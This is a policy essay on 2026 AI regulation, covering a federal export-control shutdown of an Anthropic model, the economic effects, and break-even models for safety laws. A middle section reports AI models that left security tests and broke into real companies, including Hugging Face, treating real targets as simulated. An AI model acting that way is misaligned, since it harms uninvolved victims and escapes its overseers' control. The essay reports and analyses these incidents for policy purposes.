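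The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on June 26, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, search for security risks and deal with them, and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

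Fable came back slightly less useful because Anthropic had trained a new filter that interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old one did. The new filter blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

### What the shutdown cost

Fable's users lost access to it for 19 days. They could still use Anthropic's older models, but businesses could not always switch immediately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check before switching whether their promises to customers, data rules or industry regulations required a review of the replacement. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when "a foreign government" switched it off.

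Careful customers will now plan for this to happen again. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, expects them to pay for backups, split their work among several suppliers and hesitate before relying on the most capable American models. She calls this "a real tax on productivity." That burden would fall on businesses that no frontier safety law covers.

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost. It took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If, for illustration, Fable's absence reduced that by 5%, Anthropic lost about $115 million over the 18 days to the end of June, more than 11 times the generous $10 million estimate of what a large developer spends on safety compliance in a year. Even a much smaller reduction would have cost more than a year of compliance.

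The order may also have hurt American developers abroad. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called it a wake-up call for any country that depends on others for its technology. Maldonado thinks it helped Chinese developers of open-weight models, which no American official can switch off. But European governments were already trying to rely less on American technology, and earlier in June the European Commission had proposed a package of measures to help them do so.

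Investors had reason to worry too, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would complete the sale by late May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, reasoning that Anthropic would now have to warn investors that the government could turn off its best product at short notice. Anthropic still continued its preparations and published its prospectus in October.

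Other developers may have become more cautious. The cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this style of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. He predicted that Anthropic and the government would resolve their dispute within 48 hours and have another six weeks later. The dispute lasted more than two weeks, and there is no known second order against Anthropic.

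### Would a law have prevented it?

Many people on different sides of the AI regulation debate concluded that Congress should have acted first. Bullock argues that, whether or not the danger justified the order, the government was caught by surprise and had to improvise with powers not designed for AI. Export law had never restricted access to an AI model. It has not traditionally covered people who use American software over the internet, so the House passed a bill in January to extend it to some remote access.

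The procedure, like the legal basis, was improvised. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but he said they did not have to approve a letter telling a company that it needs a license (S&P Global, 2026). War on the Rocks, a national security publication, blames the use of "blunt tools" like this order on the lack of a standard process, and calls on Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models.

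Maldonado describes a process that might have worked better. Officials would have told Anthropic about the flaw in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and restricted the model only if the fix failed. Even then, they could have limited access to the riskiest functions before banning the whole model. Researchers and software companies already handle security flaws in a similar way, and this process might have spared Fable's users most of the disruption.

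The other reading is that the government overreached against a company it disliked. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute points out that the government imposed no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order.

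If politics was the real reason, a new law might not have helped much. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. He had also cut the planned review from 90 days to at most 30, after industry leaders said the longer wait would help China. The Commerce Department still imposed a license requirement. A statute is harder to ignore than an executive order because a company can ask a court to enforce it, but the export control act is also a statute. Unless Congress limited that act too, officials who disliked a new law's hearings and deadlines could keep using export controls instead.

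A law could even make such orders easier to issue. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the news site Transformer, says the government had in effect created the kind of licensing regime that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control that criticizes both the order and Anthropic, suggests the company may welcome the precedent. The post still calls on Congress to set clear standards and transparent procedures.

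The Fable case is therefore good evidence that a government without a suitable law may still restrict AI, suddenly and at considerable cost. It is weaker evidence for any particular law. California's SB 53 had been in force for five months and did not prevent the order, because a state disclosure law cannot stop federal officials from using their own powers. A federal law would have to specify what evidence justifies a restriction, give the developer a quick hearing and stop officials from using other powers to bypass these requirements. The pending FRONTIER Act would provide the hearing.

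### When AI models broke into real companies

On July 16 the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. The models had left the test and attacked a company that had not agreed to take part. The Record reported both announcements in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

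Hugging Face was forgiving. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm and praised its help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He wanted more openness and wider access to AI for defenders, rather than restrictions on the technology. Other AI executives were less satisfied and pressed OpenAI for details, Fortune reported three days after the announcement.

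The incident led OpenAI to delay the release of a model, according to Solender and Curi (2026) in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI published a technical report in late August, with many details blacked out. Outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organization, also examined the incident, but their inquiry was limited and incomplete.

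Other AI companies besides OpenAI had similar incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

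These incidents were more serious than the one that led to the Fable order because they had victims. Yet the government is not known to have forced any of the four developers to withdraw a model over them. Officials may have been satisfied with the companies' fixes, or the Fable dispute may have made them reluctant to use export controls again. Either way, how severely the government responded in 2026 had little to do with how much harm was done, which makes it hard to predict how it would respond to a catastrophe.

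### Inquiries without legislation

Congress reacted to the break-ins mainly by asking questions. On September 10 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI and sent it 16 questions to answer by October 1. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

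Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, went much further that week, announcing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have repeatedly failed in Congress. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little came of it.

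Sanders's bill would stop every leading developer, including any whose models had never broken into anything, which fits the prediction that one company's accident can harm its rivals. But a proposal does the industry little harm until it has the votes to pass, and neither this bill nor the milder FRONTIER Act had become law by early December.

The senators were alarmed by more than the break-ins. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Hawley's letter cited three Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Politicians were therefore reacting partly to predictions of a future disaster, not only to what the models had done.

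### Americans were already uneasy

Public concern about AI had grown well before 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Most of the increase came around the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people first tried a capable chatbot, and it happened without a catastrophe.

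No known polls asked the same people, or even the same question, shortly before and shortly after the Hugging Face breach, so its effect on public opinion can't be measured. A change in opinion between 2025 and late 2026 would be hard to attribute to the breach, because Americans were also hearing about layoffs, electricity bills and chatbots that had harmed children.

### Revenue and investment kept growing

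The incidents do not appear to have frightened Anthropic's customers. The government publicly accused the company of recklessness in June, and the company disclosed its four break-ins between July and September. Its revenue over those three months was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

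Revenue growth did slow sharply, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. In dollars, the quarterly increase fell from roughly $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The company reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only 5 points of the 97-point fall. Much of the rest may be normal, since few companies can keep more than doubling their sales every quarter.

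The figures rule out a collapse, but some customers may still have left or held back because of the incidents. If Anthropic would otherwise have grown by 57%, the incidents cost it about $1.2 billion in the quarter, a loss nobody could detect from the total.

Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, but for other reasons. It mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought on short contracts, and recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Companies usually run short of computing power because they have too many customers.

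Investors seem to have stayed confident. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the rise in value of its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). Those notes would normally lose value if investors expected a public revolt against AI. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which its managers would be unlikely to do if they expected demand to disappear.

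AI use has also grown. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of American employees used AI daily in the third quarter, up from 10% a year earlier. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, within weeks of the news that one of its models had hacked another company. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half.

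### Why a catastrophe could be different

Nobody is known to have died in the 2026 break-ins, and the victims were mostly technology companies with the skills to contain the damage. People who don't worry about a break-in at a website they have never visited might react very differently if an AI-assisted attack shut down their hospital.

The reaction may also not grow steadily with the harm. Customers might tolerate ten small incidents but abandon a product after a large one, particularly if it convinced them that the earlier ones had been warnings. Past disasters give some reason to expect such jumps, since the number of deaths has predicted the public response poorly.

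A slow backlash could have begun without yet appearing in the sales figures, which end in September, only about ten weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. Many business customers have contracts that last a year or more, and legislators often take longer than five months to pass a law.

The incidents are evidence against the stronger claim that the public is so nervous about AI that any serious accident would set the industry back. Models from four leading developers attacked real companies within a few months, and demand for AI kept growing. Anyone who predicts a backlash after a catastrophe now has to explain why it would provoke one when these incidents did not, and deaths would be a plausible reason.

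### Hostility over bills, water and harm to users

American voters have acted against AI, but mainly over its data centers. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states on November 3, and nearly all went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

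These votes could slow AI more than any disclosure law, because developers cannot train or run large models without data centers. But a frontier safety law would not have prevented them, because such laws address risks like biological attacks, not higher electricity bills for people living near data centers. Lawmakers who want to avoid this backlash would do better to make data centers pay the full cost of their power and water.

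Lawsuits over harm to users are another source of hostility. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

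This anger mostly doesn't show what frontier safety laws would prevent, although their supporters sometimes cite it as if it did. Still, the different grievances could reinforce each other. A town that has fought a data center might be quicker to support a national ban after a catastrophe, and a jury that has heard about a chatbot's role in a suicide may be less likely to trust a developer's account of an accident.

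### Delays the companies chose

AI companies have also slowed themselves down. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

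Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is not clear evidence of a backlash. But it suggests that a leading developer can wait without serious harm to its business. Anthropic chose to wait six weeks while preparing to sell shares to the public, though none of the three state laws requires a delay of even a week. A delay imposed by a regulator could still do more harm, because the company could not choose when to start it or end it early if a competitor caught up.

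The delay may not make the world much safer either. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week wait would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments during the delay, and its competitors have not promised to stop training. The estimate covers only timing, so it leaves out whatever Anthropic gains by using the six weeks to improve its security.

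## When is a safety law worth what it costs in innovation?

A safety law is worth its cost if it reduces the AI sector's expected loss from a catastrophe by more than that cost. The state laws cost so little that reducing the probability of a catastrophe by about a tenth of a percentage point could be enough. A law that delayed every new model by three months might have to reduce it by nearly ten percentage points. The least certain part of the calculation is how much any such law would reduce the probability, though studies of mines, factories and hospitals provide some evidence.

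### The break-even formula

The calculation needs five numbers:

- *c* is the share of the AI sector's value that the law costs.
- *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of a catastrophe without and with the law.
- *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the shares of the sector's value that a catastrophe would destroy without and with the law.

The sector's value means what its future profits are worth today, which is a rough stand-in for innovation. Without the law, the sector's expected loss is *p*₀ × *L*₀. With the law, the sector loses *c* for certain and has a further expected loss of *p*₁ × *L*₁. The law therefore pays for the sector alone if

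*p*₀ × *L*₀ − *p*₁ × *L*₁ > *c*

If the law doesn't change how much damage a catastrophe would do, both losses equal *L*, and the condition becomes *p*₀ − *p*₁ > *c* / *L*, where *c* / *L* is the break-even risk reduction.

Suppose a law costs 0.5% of the sector's value and a catastrophe would destroy 50% of it. The law breaks even if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. A law that costs 5%, when a catastrophe would destroy only 20%, has to lower the probability by 25 points. If the probability was below 25% to begin with, the more expensive law could not pay for itself even by removing the risk completely. These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in this table of break-even risk reductions:

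| Cost of the law | Catastrophe destroys 5% | Catastrophe destroys 20% | Catastrophe destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 0.04 points |
| 0.5% | 10 points | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| 5% | 100 points | 25 points | 10 points |

The top row is closest to the current state laws, since a generous estimate of compliance costs comes to about 0.02% of Anthropic's yearly revenue. Smaller developers would pay a larger share of their revenue.

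A licensing law holds back innovation mainly by delaying it. If investors discount the future by 10% a year, a three-month delay makes profits worth about 2.4% less today, and a three-year delay makes them worth about 25% less. Judging by past disasters, a catastrophe could set the industry back several years. If a licensing agency delayed every model by three months, it would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that causes a three-year setback by about 9.5 percentage points to make up for the delay.

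A law can also be worth its cost without making a catastrophe less likely. If the probability of a catastrophe stayed at 10%, but better information helped legislators avoid a panicked ban and so cut the sector's loss from 50% to 45% of its value, the law would be worth 0.5% of that value. The law could also increase the loss, because people might be angrier at a company that had published reassuring reports before the catastrophe.

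Regulators already use break-even analysis when they cannot estimate a rule's benefits. The US Department of Homeland Security has used it for many of its major rules against terrorism, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) gives the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the cameras cost at least $200 million more than the benefits that officials could value in dollars. Officials had to decide whether the other benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children, were worth the difference.

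Sunstein recommends that regulators who cannot estimate even a range for a benefit should specify the conditions under which it would justify the cost. Supporters of an AI law could do the same by stating how much they expect it to reduce risk and why.

### Adding harm to everyone else

The formula so far leaves out the people a catastrophe would kill or injure. American agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI sector is worth $5 trillion. The break-even risk reductions then change as follows:

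| Law | Sector's losses only | With 100,000 deaths | With 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.5%; catastrophe destroys 50% | 1 point | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Costs 5%; catastrophe destroys 20% | 25 points | 12.5 points | 2.3 points |

The more expensive law costs $250 billion. A catastrophe that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm to the victims and $1 trillion to the sector, so the law would break even if it reduced the risk of such a catastrophe by about 2.3 percentage points. Even if the sector recovered immediately and lost nothing, preventing the deaths would justify the law at a reduction of 2.5 points.

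The result depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. An event that barely met California's definition, with about 50 deaths, would add only $500 million and hardly change it. The case for an expensive law therefore rests mostly on the small chance of an enormous disaster.

Customers' losses belong in the calculation too. If AI is worth twice as much to customers as to the companies that sell it, the cost of the law and the cost of a backlash both triple. With no deaths, the more expensive law therefore still breaks even at 25 points. With a million deaths, its break-even point rises from 2.3 to 5.8 points, so leaving out customers would make the law look better than it is.

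People who accept cost-benefit analysis reach opposite conclusions. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without giving special weight to future generations. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because he thinks regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits. They disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and how much regulation would cost.

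### Slowing down to learn

Economists have also asked how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modeled an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If a disaster occurs, some industries cannot switch back. The model's central assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology.

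Under that assumption, adoption should start slowly and speed up as years pass without a disaster. In the paper's main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after an average of 20 years. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

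In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and people lose little by waiting for something that will be even more valuable later. The published version, by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits this result to technologies whose damage would be large. Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

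In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that people may discover some harms only by using the technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 4 in each. Using it for one period produces an average net loss of 0.2. But if that period reveals whether the technology is harmful, people can continue using it only if it isn't, for an average gain of 0.7 in the second period. Trying it therefore produces an average net gain of 0.5 over both periods. If people could not stop using it, they would lose 0.4 on average.

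Gans's objection is strong for harms such as misinformation or cheating in schools, which are hard to study in a laboratory. It is weaker for catastrophes, because nobody should release an AI model to find out whether it will help someone start a pandemic. Developers can still learn a lot from smaller incidents, as they did from the break-ins of 2026. Incident reports fit both models fairly well, because they help people learn more from whatever use is allowed. Releasing an AI model's weights is the clearest irreversible step, so it deserves more caution than releasing a product the developer can switch off.

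In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. They assume that a company cannot undo an expansion of the technology, cares less than society does about the harm, and may know things the regulator doesn't. In their model, a cap on how fast the company can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, does at least as well in the worst case as any other policy. But the regulator must set the cap correctly, and officials who misread the evidence could stop useful work or allow dangerous work. None of the state laws has such a cap.

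### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He values a year of an average American's life at six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI for a while. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so they should stop immediately.

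How long they should continue at a 1% annual risk depends on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

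The answer changes again if AI helps people live longer. In a second model, Jones treats the extinction risk as a single gamble. If the benefits fade quickly, people should accept a risk of at most about 5% for 10% growth alone, but up to 29% if AI also halves death rates. This is one of the best arguments for moving quickly, because people also die when a cure is delayed.

The main weakness of these models is that people can only accept the gamble or refuse it. Houlden extends *The A.I. Dilemma* to include two other options, pausing to work on safety and pursuing economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that both weaken the case for accepting a high risk. A safety law is closer to those options than to a permanent ban. Jones himself notes that it may be best to delay AI until further safety work stops lowering the risk.

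In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction over a decade. He also assumes that safety spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's national income would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for ten years, even if people care only about themselves.

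This figure depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. When Jones varied his assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. It would also be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective as in his main example. Jones assumed the effectiveness of spending because he had no measurements of it, so his results support a search for effective safety measures more than they support any particular law.

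### Waiting before writing the rules

Opponents can reasonably argue that legislators should learn more before committing to a rule. Pindyck (1998) explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that waiting has value when a policy forces companies to spend money they cannot recover, because new evidence may show that the policy was unnecessary. He applies the same reasoning to permanent damage, where acting early has value because new evidence may come too late.

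In his basic model, the harm from pollution drifts up and down unpredictably, and adopting the policy means permanently committing to its whole cost. Uncertainty then raises the level of harm at which the government should act. With a 4% discount rate and harm that has no trend but typically varies by about 20% a year, the government should wait until the harm is twice as large as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require.

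That result assumes harm grows gradually enough for the government to watch it and still act in time. An AI catastrophe could happen suddenly, and a stolen or published model would stay in circulation. Waiting also makes less sense for a rule that is cheap and easy to repeal, such as a disclosure law, which produces some of the evidence that legislators would be waiting for. Pindyck's argument is more persuasive against a licensing agency, since companies would reorganize their work around it and could not recover the lost time.

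### The least certain number

The fall in the probability of a catastrophe, *p*₀ − *p*₁, is the least certain quantity in the formula. Estimates of compliance costs could be several times too high or too low, and estimates of the damage to the sector are even less reliable. But the compliance costs and the damage are both probably above zero, whereas a badly designed law might not reduce the risk at all.

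Experts disagree sharply even about the starting probability. When Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are far more pessimistic. In their worked example, which Gan (2026) uses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75% if AI develops at full speed.

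The dispute matters because a law that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth far more if the risk was high. If a catastrophe would destroy the entire sector, such a law would be worth 7.5% of the sector's value when the initial chance of catastrophe was 75%, and 0.5% when it was 5%.

Gan shows that much also depends on how well safety research works. He models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months of a developer's entire computing power, they need about 17 months, and the regulator has 30. If safety research is half as productive, the regulator cannot keep both promises.

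In Gan's scenario, putting safety research first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, even with safety research not much more productive than the minimum. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not weigh the loss against the lower risk, but under the formula, losing 13% to reduce the risk by 67 points is worthwhile if a catastrophe would destroy more than about 19% of that value. Gan takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

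### Do disclosure, reporting and audits prevent accidents?

These duties have reduced harm in some other industries. Since 2010, American law has required mining companies listed on the stock market to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines. Injuries fell by about 13% and safety citations by about 11%, while output per worker fell by roughly 1%. The extra publicity evidently made the mines safer but slightly less productive.

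Inspections have worked too. California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which let Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compare them with similar eligible businesses it did not choose. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses, and the researchers found no loss of jobs. But those inspectors could enter a workplace and impose fines for the dangers they found, whereas under California's AI law the state mostly receives documents.

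The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who hires the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution. Illinois lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, so its law resembles the system that failed. Legislators could fix this without making the audits much more expensive.

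Disclosure can also backfire. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons and hospitals avoided very sick patients, some of whom did worse as a result. An AI developer could similarly avoid the tests most likely to produce embarrassing results, particularly if a law lets it choose which tests to run.

Reducing common injuries also doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its plants were becoming safer. An independent panel later concluded that those rates were a poor measure of the risk of a major explosion. A law could likewise reduce minor AI incidents without making a biological attack less likely.

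Direct evidence about AI will take time, because catastrophes are rare. If a law cut the yearly probability of one from 1% to 0.5%, people would have to wait a century or more to see the difference. Researchers will have to study more frequent events instead, such as stolen weights or models that escape a test. Within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, other developers reported several similar break-ins. The disclosure may have prompted them to look, or they may already have been looking.

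The mining study allows a rough test of the state laws. Suppose disclosure lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe by 13%, the same proportion by which mining injuries fell, and a catastrophe would destroy 20% of the AI sector's value. Counting only benefits to the sector, a law costing 0.02% of the sector's value would pay for itself if the starting probability was above about 0.8%. A law costing 0.5% would need a starting probability of about 19%. If disclosure did not reduce the probability or the damage, neither law would pay for itself.
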